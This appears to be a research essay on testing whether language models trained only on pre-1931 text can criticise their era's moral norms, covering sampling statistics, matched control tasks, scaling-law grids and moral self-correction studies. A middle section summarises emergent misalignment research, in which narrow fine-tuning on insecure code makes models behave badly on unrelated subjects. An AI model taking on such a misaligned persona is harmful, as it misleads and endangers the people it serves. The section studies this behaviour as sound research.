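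That shift might come from the word "dismissed" rather than from marriage. To check, the experimenter would run the same comparison on a teacher dismissed for drunkenness, and on a married man whom the board kept. The endings "unjust" and "just" also need care, because "This was just" can continue in dozens of ways that express no approval.

Paired scoring can detect a slight leaning in a model too weak to write a coherent paragraph. But because the experimenter writes the criticism being scored, the method can't show that the model would ever produce it unprompted.

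### Continuing a period genre

The most natural test for a pretrained model is to have it continue a document in which criticism would be expected. A parliamentary debate works well because somebody has to oppose the motion. The prompt could give the date and the motion, a short speech in favour of dismissing married teachers, and then the words "The honourable Member for Leeds, in opposing the motion, said". TypewriterLM should be able to reproduce the form, since its corpus contains 193 million tokens of Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. A sermon is also useful, because preachers commonly start from a general principle and apply it to their listeners' conduct, which is the step that a model with a reasoning limit would fail to make.

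This method can also test Polay and colleagues' explanation. If talkie has learned only the views of elite white men, it should continue the opening of an editorial from a Black newspaper or a suffrage magazine much as it would any other editorial. If it instead writes a competent attack on segregated schools, it has learned more viewpoints than its chat version expresses, and its direct answers reflect which viewpoint the question elicits.

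A genre prompt shows what a model can write but not how often it would. *Wieszcz-XIX* makes this distinction about its sample of an antisemitic newspaper column. The prompt named the topic, so the sample shows only that the model can write such a column when asked. Measuring how often it produces such writing requires a separate set of neutral prompts. Likewise, if a model writes a speech against the marriage rule because the prompt called for one, the speech shows only that the model can write one.

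Talkie seems suited to this kind of test. Its chat version scored higher than the other open-weight models and GPT-4o on *Chronologic*'s generative tasks, such as writing a passage that might have appeared in a given context. But it was only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade, and it tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century. *Chronologic* suggests this is because more of talkie's training text comes from the later decades. An experimenter who asks talkie for a speech from 1850 may therefore get arguments from the 1920s, which are not evidence of what people could have argued in 1850.

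### How many samples are enough

Suppose a model criticises a practice in a fraction r of its answers to a prompt. The chance that n independent answers contain no criticism is (1 − r)ⁿ. If the experimenter sees none, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for large n

If none of 300 sampled replies contains criticism, we can be 95 percent confident that the model's rate of criticism is below 0.99 percent. A single uncritical reply, like the one about the Black professor, is compatible with any rate up to 95 percent. Even if all 25 completions that Yakura and colleagues drew for a sentence were on the same side, the other side could still appear up to 11 percent of the time.

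The number of samples needed depends on how much dissent the corpus contains. In the earlier example, 6.7 percent of opinionated passages opposed a practice, so a perfect imitator asked for an opinion 300 times should dissent about 20 times. It would almost never give 300 answers without dissent, so a model that does must have lost or suppressed criticism that its corpus contains. If only one opinionated passage in 1,000 opposed the practice, a perfect imitator would produce no dissent in 300 samples about 74 percent of the time. The experimenter would need about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one dissenting answer.

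The 300 answers also have to come from separate conversations, sampled at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so 300 samples provide little more information than one. If the people or the judge model marking the answers recognise only 80 percent of critical ones, the upper limit rises from 0.99 to about 1.24 percent.

The bound also applies only to the prompts used. Even if 300 answers to one question contain no criticism, a different wording might produce it in a third of cases. Spreading the 300 samples over ten wordings helps, but the 1 percent bound then applies to the average rate across the ten. For any single wording, 30 answers without criticism rule out only rates above about 9.5 percent.

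### Rare opinions without reasons

With enough samples, a model will criticise almost anything at least once. Levine and colleagues counted a Python problem as solved when a model got it right at least once in 100 attempts. This is reasonable for programming because a test can check the program, and random text almost never passes. A moral verdict is much easier to reach by accident. A model that usually writes "a married woman should not keep her post" can reverse its verdict by leaving out "not".

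Searching for surprising output makes the problem worse. In *Who does Talkie say it is when you change one neuron?*, the historian Breen asked talkie "Who are you?" while artificially raising or lowering the output of individual neurons, the small units inside the network. The identities it gave included an Egyptian cleanser of sins and Rebellion personified. One part of the search tried 5,984 such changes and 813 pairs of neurons, and an AI system then picked 42 replies that were surprising, specific and readable. A reply found this way does not show that talkie has hidden rebellious views. Breen treats a surprising reply as a lead to follow up and warns that the effects may change with the wording of the question.

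A fair test therefore compares criticism of the practice with opinions that are about as rare in the corpus but that nobody there gives reasons for. Suppose 30 of 3,000 samples from talkie contain an objection to dismissing married teachers. The experimenter would also ask whether school boards should dismiss left-handed teachers or prefer teachers born in summer, and count the unusual answers in 3,000 samples for each question. If each question also gets about 30 unusual answers, the objections to the marriage rule are probably noise. If each gets only about six, the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

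The experimenter should use several of these comparison opinions, since any one may be more common in the corpus than it seems. Readers who don't know the purpose of the test should also mark whether each answer gives a reason that supports its verdict. Random sampling can easily flip a verdict, but is much less likely to produce four sentences that argue consistently for the flipped verdict.

### The same contradiction about tolls

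A model that never criticises the marriage rule might be unable to spot a contradiction on any subject. Researchers can test this by giving it a contradiction of the same logical form on a subject that stirs little moral feeling.

In both versions below, a rule makes a decision depend on a single quality. Two cases are equal in that quality, but an official treats them differently for another reason.

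| | Moral version | Toll version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Posts depend only on skill in teaching | Tolls depend only on the weight of the cart |
| Equal cases | Two teachers are equally skilled | Two carts weigh the same |
| Different treatment | The board dismisses one because she has married | The keeper charges one double because it is red |
| Excuse | Her husband can support her | The carter's master can afford it |

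The question for both versions is whether the official has kept to the rule. The toll version needs an excuse because period authors defended the marriage rule with one, and leaving it out would make the toll version easier. The two versions should also match in length and use equally common words. Some items should contain no breach, for example because one cart is heavier, so that a model can't score well by always finding fault. Overcharging a carter is a little unfair, so a cautious experimenter would add another version in which fairness isn't at issue, such as one about a librarian who shelves books by size.

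If the model fails on both versions, weak reasoning is the likely cause, and its failure to criticise the marriage rule is not evidence of a separate moral limit. If it succeeds with tolls but fails with teachers, the failure needs another explanation. Period authors may have repeated the excuse about husbands so often that it is the most probable continuation, or post-training on etiquette manuals may have made conventional answers more likely. A model that succeeds only on the moral version has probably copied a dissenter's argument and would fail on a new case.

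Suppose the model is tested on 200 matched pairs and gets both versions right in 80 pairs, only the toll version in 70, only the moral version in 10, and neither in 40. The comparison depends on the 80 pairs where it gets exactly one version right. If the two versions were equally hard, these pairs would split roughly 40 to 40, so a split of 70 to 10 is strong evidence that the moral subject makes the task harder.

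Weak models may need help with the format before the comparison is informative. Levine and colleagues put several working programs in the prompt when they tested talkie on Python. An experimenter could similarly show a few solved toll disputes before asking about the teacher, which would demonstrate the form of the answer without adding any moral argument. The experimenter could also give both versions to talkie's modern twin. If both models solved the toll disputes but only the twin identified the problem with the marriage rule, the difference would have to come from the training text or the post-training, because the models are the same size. Comparing the models before post-training would rule out the second explanation.

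### Why modern wording can mislead

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further for a short period) on a narrow dataset makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the original 2025 experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws, and it then behaved badly on subjects unconnected with code. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the effect depended mainly on the apparent intention behind the code.

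According to an October 2026 report, emergent misalignment also appears in talkie, but only when the fine-tuning data suits its period. No primary account giving the datasets, test questions or rates seems to be available yet, so the result is worth following up but not yet established.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in modern models that was associated with a kind of character and was present before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. Fine-tuning therefore seems to activate a character the model already has. Talkie could have learned about villains from novels, sermons and trial reports, but nothing in its corpus connects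 insecure Python code with villainy. It might associate villainy with advice from a swindler or a seller of quack medicines.

If so, a test in modern terms could miss a disposition that talkie has. The same risk applies to moral criticism. "Is gender discrimination in the workplace acceptable?" uses "gender" and "workplace" in ways that were rare or unknown in 1930, while "Ought a school board to dismiss a mistress upon her marriage?" concerns a dispute that newspapers of the time reported. If talkie gives a conventional or confused answer to the modern question, the wording may be the reason. Modern wording could also steer the model towards later views, if the only documents in the corpus that discuss "gender discrimination" leaked in from later decades.

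Results can depend on the choice of questions even when a modern model is asked about modern topics. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an openly available model, on wrong career advice and then asked it 44 questions. Misalignment rates varied greatly from question to question and were generally highest on those about safety and harm, which were closest to the bad advice. Someone who asked only a few questions further from that advice could have concluded that little was wrong.

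Emergent misalignment also shows a risk in using fine-tuning to draw out hidden views. If a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, a model that starts to criticise its era after fine-tuning may have learned to do so from the fine-tuning itself. Putting solved toll disputes in the prompt is safer because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

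## Varying parameters and data separately

If talkie never criticises a practice, even when tested with direct questions, paired statements and genre prompts, the model may be too small or may have learned from too little text. Machine-learning researchers have a formula for how model size and the amount of training text affect the pretraining score, and much of its logic also applies to moral criticism.

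### The scaling formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They modelled the final cross-entropy, where lower is better, as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The researchers estimated the other five quantities from their runs.

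E is the entropy of the text, which scaling can't reduce. The size penalty, A/N^α, arises because a model with few parameters can't represent every pattern in the text. The data penalty, B/D^β, arises because the model learns from a limited sample in a limited number of steps. Both penalties shrink slowly. If α is 0.35, halving the size penalty takes about seven times as many parameters.

To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, which has 280 billion, using about the same amount of compute, because it trained on more than four times as much text. Someone who compared only these two models without accounting for the data might have concluded that extra parameters do harm.

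*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. The new constants differed noticeably from the original ones, mainly because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
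| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

For talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, the corrected fit gives a size penalty of 482.01 / (13 × 10⁹)^0.3478, or about 0.146. The data penalty is 2,085.43 / (260 × 10⁹)^0.3658, or about 0.139. The same calculation for two other period-trained models gives:

| Model | Tokens processed | Size penalty, original / corrected | Data penalty, original / corrected |
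|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 22 billion | 0.240 / 0.236 | 0.464 / 0.344 |
| TypewriterLM | 140 billion (54 billion, repeated) | 0.184 / 0.179 | 0.274 / 0.175 |
| talkie | 260 billion | 0.151 / 0.146 | 0.230 / 0.139 |

Under both fits, GPT-1900 loses more from having too little text than from having too few parameters. For talkie, the original fit makes the data penalty about 1.5 times the size penalty, while the corrected fit makes the two almost equal, so doubling either parameters or text would improve the score by about 0.031. They are almost equal because talkie was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Besiroglu and colleagues find most efficient.

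These constants describe modern text, so the numbers only illustrate the method. The three Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* allow a rough check because they differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. Increasing the parameters from 47 million to 349 million improved the score by 0.43, while the corrected constants predict 0.52. Part of that difference may come from the Polish models' shorter tokens. An experimenter would have to estimate new constants for each period corpus.

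### A similar curve for moral criticism

Let C be the share of test questions on which a model gives an answer in one of the two highest grades, extension or rejection. The analogous curve is

C(N, D) = C∞ − a/N^γ − b/D^δ

where C∞ is the share that the model approaches as both parameters and text grow without limit. It is the candidate for a ceiling on what pretraining can achieve. If the experimenter enlarges only the model, the curve levels off earlier, at C∞ − b/D^δ, and the shortage of text looks like part of the ceiling.

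The analogy is weak in several places. Hoffmann and colleagues derive their three terms from a standard decomposition of prediction error, but nobody has a comparable derivation for moral criticism. The curve for C also assumes that criticism never falls as models grow, but it might well fall if small models criticise a practice by accident and larger ones imitate their period more exactly. C can't go below zero, so the curve can't describe a range in which every model scores zero.

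The pretraining score is a poor substitute for C. Suppose learning a dissenter's argument improves a model's predictions by 2 nats (the unit of these scores) on one token in 100,000. The average score improves by only 0.00002, while the margin of error on each Polish model's score is 0.012, which is 600 times as large. E also means something different from C∞, because a model that reached E would imitate its period perfectly.

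Even for the ordinary score, we can learn little about the limit from a few runs. A curve through the three Polish models has an exponent of 0.202, and I estimate from the published scores that its limit would be near 1.81.

When the same models were scored on a smaller sample of text, the exponent was 0.355. A curve with that exponent through the smallest and largest models has a limit near 2.26. The largest model scored 2.67, so it could improve about twice as much under the first curve as under the second.

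Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that this problem is general. They fitted the formula to artificial data and found two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit. When extended to 300 times the training range, the curves differed by a factor of about 75 in the computation needed to reach the same score. An estimate of C∞ would probably be even less certain, because moral scores are noisier and the form of the curve is a guess.

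### A grid of sizes and corpora

Researchers can't separate the effects of size and data by training a single large model. If the planned GPT-3-level talkie criticised segregation, the cause might be its extra parameters, its extra text or both. If it did not, it might still have too few parameters or too little text. The talkie team has already trained a series of smaller period models and found slow but steady improvement at Python. However, Levine and colleagues plot those results against total computation, which also combines size and data.

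Two models by Hla, who publishes as mhla, come closest to a comparison of data alone. *GPT-1905* describes a model with the same 3.29 billion parameters as GPT-1900, but trained on about 40 billion tokens instead of 22 billion. However, its cutoff is five years later, so any new criticism could come from what people wrote in those years rather than from the extra data. No published comparison of the two models' moral answers seems to exist.

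A better experiment would train one model for each combination of, say, four model sizes and four corpus sizes, all with the same cutoff, tokenizer and training method. The table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of questions on which each model extends a principle to a new case.

| Parameters | 4 billion tokens | 16 billion | 64 billion | 256 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
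| 0.8 billion | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 billion | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 12.8 billion | 2 | 3 | 8 | 19 |

Enlarging only the model, with the smallest corpus, gives 2 percent every time, and so does enlarging only the corpus, with the smallest model. An experimenter who ran just one of these series might report a ceiling, although the rest of the grid shows that model size and data help when they increase together.

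Work on ordinary pretraining scores also favours a full grid. In *Skaling* (2026), fitting the Chinchilla formula to an L-shaped set of runs instead of a full grid made its error on the most distant predictions about four times as large on one dataset. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) notes that separating the effect of size from that of data requires good runs across a wide range of both, whereas predicting a score from total computation does not.

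A team that can already train talkie could also train the grid. The sixteen runs would together take about 1.7 times the computation used to train talkie, by the usual approximation of 6ND operations per run, and the largest run accounts for more than half of that. Training the nine smallest combinations a second time, from different random starting points, would add about a tenth of talkie's computation.

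### Keeping the dissent share fixed

The four corpora should be nested, so that each contains all the text of the next smaller one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) built their datasets this way in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Nesting prevents a smaller corpus from containing an unusual pamphlet that the larger ones lack.

The samples also have to contain the same mix of sources. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur reports that his training program would by default have set aside the last 1 percent of an alphabetical list for testing. That portion included every document from the literary library but only 113 of the 291,655 from the Internet Archive. Nested corpora built from such a list would differ in their sources as well as their size. It is safer to draw whole documents at random within each decade, source and genre.

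Random sampling keeps the share of passages about a practice that dissent from it roughly constant, but chance can change that share noticeably when dissent is rare. If the largest corpus has 640 dissenting passages, the smallest should have about 10, but could easily have 6 or 14. The experimenter can avoid this by sampling the dissenting documents separately, in the same proportion as the rest.

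Even if criticism makes up the same share of both corpora, the larger one gives the model 640 chances to learn it instead of 10. A model trained on the larger corpus may therefore criticise the practice more only because it has read an argument often enough to repeat it. One remedy is to also train models on a version of each corpus with all known criticism of the practice removed. If larger filtered corpora still lead to more criticism, the additional text must have helped in another way, perhaps by supplying facts or examples of reasoning. Comparing results from the filtered and unfiltered versions would also show how much the original criticism contributed.

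Researchers could also train one model on the same 16 billion tokens four times and another of the same size on 64 billion tokens once. Both would receive the same amount of training, so if the second criticised the practice more often, the likely cause would be the content of the extra text.

### How much period text there is

An experimenter can't extend the corpus side of the grid very far. If the talkie team collects a trillion tokens, the data penalty under the corrected constants will be about 0.085 after one pass, compared with 0.139 now. Historical text runs out sooner in smaller languages. Kocur drew 6.7 billion tokens from about 358,000 Polish items in the Internet Archive, downloading until the search returned nothing new. Some of Poland's best newspaper collections were in another library, but he couldn't download from it at the time.

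Poor scanning makes the shortage worse. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on machine-scanned and human-transcribed versions of the same pre-1931 texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the raw scans achieved 30 percent of the performance of those trained on the human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. If each cleaned token were 70 percent as useful as a human-transcribed one, which is only a guess, talkie's 260 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 180 billion clean ones. Its data penalty would then rise to about 0.159, making data a larger problem than model size.

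Scanning errors may damage arguments especially. Kocur checked twenty passages by hand and found that eleven were readable, with errors in 0.68 percent of characters. The other nine were beyond repair, often because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns. A model can still learn words and short phrases from such a page, but it can't learn how an argument runs from one sentence to the next. Kocur's cleaning program also removed lines with few alphabetic words, and those lines contained 52 percent of all the digits in the text. Such a rule removes tables of wages or deaths, which a critic might need as evidence.

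Going through the text several times helps, up to a point. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters four times on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion. They estimate the amount of new text that repeated text is worth as

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is about 15. TypewriterLM went through 54 billion tokens 2.59 times, so R is 1.59 and D′ is about 135 billion, close to the 140 billion it processed. Four passes through a trillion tokens would be worth about 3.7 trillion.

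The formula assumes that extra passes never do harm, which is too optimistic. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that models with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens, eventually got worse with more passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this overfitting, which in its simplest form is

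P × R × N/U

where P is a constant estimated from the runs. The penalty grows with the number of parameters per unique token, so large models trained repeatedly on small corpora suffer most. In the proposed grid, the model with 12.8 billion parameters has 3.2 parameters for each token of the smallest corpus. If the experimenter trained it on that corpus many times, it might perform badly because it had memorised the text, and this could look like a moral ceiling. Stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, reduced the penalty by about 70 percent in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments.

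Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding Python code to the training data could help as much as doubling the text, even on natural-language tasks. Researchers can't use this method on a period-trained model without including data from after its cutoff.

Evans suggests generating more training text from the period's own writing. An experimenter would train a weak model on clean period text, have it paraphrase and rearrange real documents, and train a better model on the originals and the new versions. This avoids modern influence, and the varied wording may help a model learn the content. But paraphrases add no new facts or testimony, and a weak model may replace a dissenter's unusual argument with a more common one. The experimenter should therefore measure the dissent share again in the generated text. Rewriting every document the same number of times would at least prevent the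 weak model from affecting how many versions each document gets.

### Why a flat result may not be a ceiling

If criticism stays near zero across the whole grid, the models may still be too small or trained on too little text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argues that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. If spotting a value conflict is one of these abilities, a grid that ends at 12.8 billion parameters could miss it.

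Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the main objection, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argue that many jumps result from how a test is scored. Suppose a moral argument needs five correct steps, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p. It completes the argument with probability p⁵, so as p rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the success rate goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. A test that counts only complete arguments would show almost nothing at first and then a sudden improvement.

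This objection probably doesn't explain every case. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* itself reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, notes that models trained from different random starting points can split into two groups, so their average may rise smoothly even if individual models do not. Each Polish model was trained only once, and if the same were true of a period grid, differences due to chance could easily look like effects of size.

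For moral criticism, the experimenter can measure partial progress as well as success by scoring each step of an argument separately and using the paired-statement method to see whether the probability of a critical ending is rising. If it rises steadily while the model still writes no criticism, the absence of criticism is weak evidence for a ceiling. If both measures stay flat while the models get much better at the matching toll disputes, a ceiling becomes more plausible, though a threshold beyond the tested range remains possible.

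It may also help to plot moral scores against pretraining loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a proposal by Du and colleagues to define emergence by this loss rather than by model size. In the grid, a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little might reach the same loss. If the large model criticised its era more often, the number of parameters would matter in a way that the loss does not capture.

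### Reporting the range tested

A careful report of a flat result would give the range of sizes and corpora, the cutoff, the dissent share, the number of samples and what else improved. Part of it might read: "From 0.2 to 12.8 billion parameters and from 4 to 256 billion tokens, no model extended the principle in 3,000 answers, while accuracy on toll disputes rose from 30 to 75 percent." By the earlier calculation, this would rule out rates above about 0.1 percent for each model on those prompts, but not a higher rate in a larger model.

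Any prediction beyond the grid should be given as a range of values from all the curves that fit the results about equally well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grew. The largest run in the proposed grid would use about as much computation as talkie, and Inkling used roughly 550 times that amount. That gap is wider than the 300-fold one over which Mlodozeniec and Frei's two nearly identical fits diverged.

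## How scale has changed moral judgment in modern models

Nobody has trained a full grid of period models, but researchers have compared modern models of many sizes on moral questions. Larger models come closer to people's average verdicts, but they don't reliably give better reasons, and studies disagree on whether they are more consistent.

### Agreement with human verdicts

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, the number of people and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto compared the models' choices with those from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around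 the world. The distance between a model and the human average is

D = √Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

where mᵢ is the effect of factor i on the model's choices, hᵢ is its effect on people's choices, and the sum runs over the nine factors. For example, if a model spares a group 60 percent of the time when its members are young and 40 percent when they are elderly, with everything else equal, the effect of age is 0.2.

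The distance shrank in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters reduced it by about 21 percent, so halving it would take about a thousand times as many. At that rate, a model of talkie's size would be only about 13 percent closer to people than one of GPT-1900's size. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Release date explained none of the remaining variation once Takemoto allowed for size, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is too short a period to detect slow improvements in training.

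Part of the trend may come from small models answering at random. A model that ignored all nine factors would have a distance of √Σhᵢ², and that distance would shrink as soon as the model began to respond to them roughly as people do. This would look like moral improvement even if the model had only become better at reading the question.

Agreement with people is also a poor measure of criticism. For talkie, the equivalent measure would be agreement with public opinion in 1930, and a higher score would mean that it imitated its era better. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), smaller models strongly endorsed impartial beneficence, the view that we should care equally about everyone's welfare, including that of strangers. Larger models were closer to the general public, who endorse it less. A philosopher who accepts impartial beneficence would say that scale had made the models worse.

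### The dispute over moral self-correction

The best-known claim of a size threshold concerns moral self-correction, the ability to give a less biased answer when asked to. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested eight sizes of Anthropic model, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained them all with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours the kinds of answers human raters prefer.

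One test was BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab with a phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable using it. The description doesn't settle this, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A bias score of 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias. Asking a 175-billion-parameter model not to rely on stereotypes cut its score by about 43 percent, and having it first write out how to avoid them cut the score by about 84 percent. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to reduce bias when asked appears at 22 billion parameters.

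On BBQ, however, the smaller models had almost no bias to correct. Without a request to avoid stereotypes, the bias score stayed near zero up to 22 billion parameters, then rose abruptly to about 0.20. The pronoun test, Winogender, is better evidence for a threshold. The models chose "his", "her" or "their" in sentences about workers such as nurses. Without the request, their use of female pronouns followed the real share of women in each job about equally closely at every size. The request weakened this link only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

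In a third experiment, on admitting students to a law class, the change appeared at 52 billion parameters. A model of that size was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. When asked to be fair, it was about 5 points more likely to admit the Black student.

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two tests on seven models from other developers. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion, gave fairer answers when asked to. A model with 1 billion parameters got worse, and two GPT-2 models with fewer than 1 billion could not produce answers in the right format. The researchers put the threshold for this improvement at 3.8 billion parameters.

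| | Ganguli and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One Anthropic series in eight sizes | Seven models from four families |
| Post-training | Same feedback data at every size | Different in each family |
| BBQ measure | Bias score, which averages zero for random answers | Share of answers that say nobody can tell |
| Pronoun measure | Match between pronouns and job statistics | Share of answers that use "they" |
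| Reported threshold | 22 billion parameters | 3.8 billion parameters |

The change in scoring matters because a model that guesses at random scores as unbiased on Anthropic's BBQ measure but gets most questions wrong on the later one. A small model therefore had room to improve in the second study but not in the first. The models' training also changed. Phi-3, which Microsoft had tuned for safety, did better on BBQ than every Llama 2 model, including one with 18 times as many parameters, so training evidently mattered more than size in that comparison. The figure of 3.8 billion is imprecise because the study included no model between 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters.

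Later work suggests that asking a model to correct itself brings out something it has already learned. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that repeated instructions activate moral concepts, which then stabilise the answers. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found in six models that self-correction prompts shift internal activity along identifiable directions. Adding the same shift directly could change the models' behaviour more than the prompt did. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are poor at both detecting moral problems by themselves and using outside feedback.

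If so, self-correction depends on whether the model's corpus contains a suitable concept. The American journalist Walter Lippmann gave the word "stereotype" its modern social meaning in 1922, so a request to avoid stereotypes would probably have little effect on TypewriterLM. "Judge each applicant upon his merits" would be a fairer instruction.

### The quality of stated reasons

Some researchers score a model's reasoning rather than its verdict, because a model can reach the usual verdict for bad reasons or an unusual one for good reasons. For *MoReBench*, 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests or explain a trade-off. A judge model then checked which criteria each model's reasoning met.

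The largest model did not get the highest overall score in any of the five families compared. The table gives the percentage of criteria met for logical process, which covers how well a model weighs considerations against one another.

| Family | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| Claude 4 | 43.3 | – | 51.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26.9 | 33.2 | 28.4 |
| gpt-oss (120 and 20 billion parameters) | 47.0 | – | 54.5 |
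| Qwen3 (235 and 30 billion parameters) | 65.1 | – | 64.7 |

The researchers suggest that small models have to write out steps that larger ones can do internally, and longer working meets more criteria. When they calculated each score per 1,000 characters, using the average length of the working, the largest model came first in four of the five families. This correction is severe, since working that is twice as long needs twice the score to get the same result. Neither ranking establishes whether larger models reason better about morality. Companies with closed models tend to release only summaries of the working, which makes comparisons between families less reliable.

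General ability did not predict the scores either. The scores' correlations with tests of mathematics, programming, general reasoning and user preference ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. An advantage of the method for studying period-trained models is that it doesn't seem to reward a particular conclusion. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

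In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified models' justifications using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through respect for law and social order, to universal principles. Of more than 600 responses from 13 models, 86 percent were at stages 5 and 6. Only about 20 percent of human adults are at those stages, and about half are at stage 4. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged stage 5.17. Grouping the models by size explained only about 5 percent of the variation in scores.

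Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that post-training teaches a model the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. Their best evidence is that some models, mostly middle-sized ones, paired high-stage justifications with choices more typical of lower stages. Their comparison with a model tuned for programming is less convincing. That model's moral vocabulary was sparser, as the explanation predicts, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of a general model of similar size from the same company. Kasat and colleagues also concede that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the answers that human feedback rewards.

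### Consistency across related cases

Consistency matters for period-trained models because a critic often begins by noticing that people have judged two similar cases differently. The evidence that larger models are more consistent is weak, mainly because studies tested different kinds of change.

Rewording a question has little effect on the moral verdicts of the best current models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five of them on ten pairs of reworded scenarios, and each model kept its verdict in at least nine pairs. With so few pairs, the true rates of agreement could be considerably lower.

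Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, found much more inconsistency in three models with 7, 8 and 20 billion parameters. They asked each model three related questions about the same scenario, to be answered from the standpoint of one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. An AI system and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked each pair for contradictions. Contradiction rates ranged from almost zero to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the scenario. Passing this test is much harder than giving the same yes-or-no verdict when only the wording changes, so the difference between the two studies' results doesn't show an effect of size. The related questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences between answers may have been justified.

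Studies that compare large and small models have produced conflicting results. In *Right vs. Right* (2024), two models with 7 billion parameters changed 21.0 and 31.9 percent of their choices when the prompt described bad consequences, while larger models changed fewer. But someone who judges actions by their results should change their mind in such cases, so the larger models may have been more rigid. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) presented the same dilemmas in different formats, sometimes asking models about their agreement with one option and sometimes asking them to choose among several. Llama-3-70B was the least consistent model, followed by Llama-3.1-405B.

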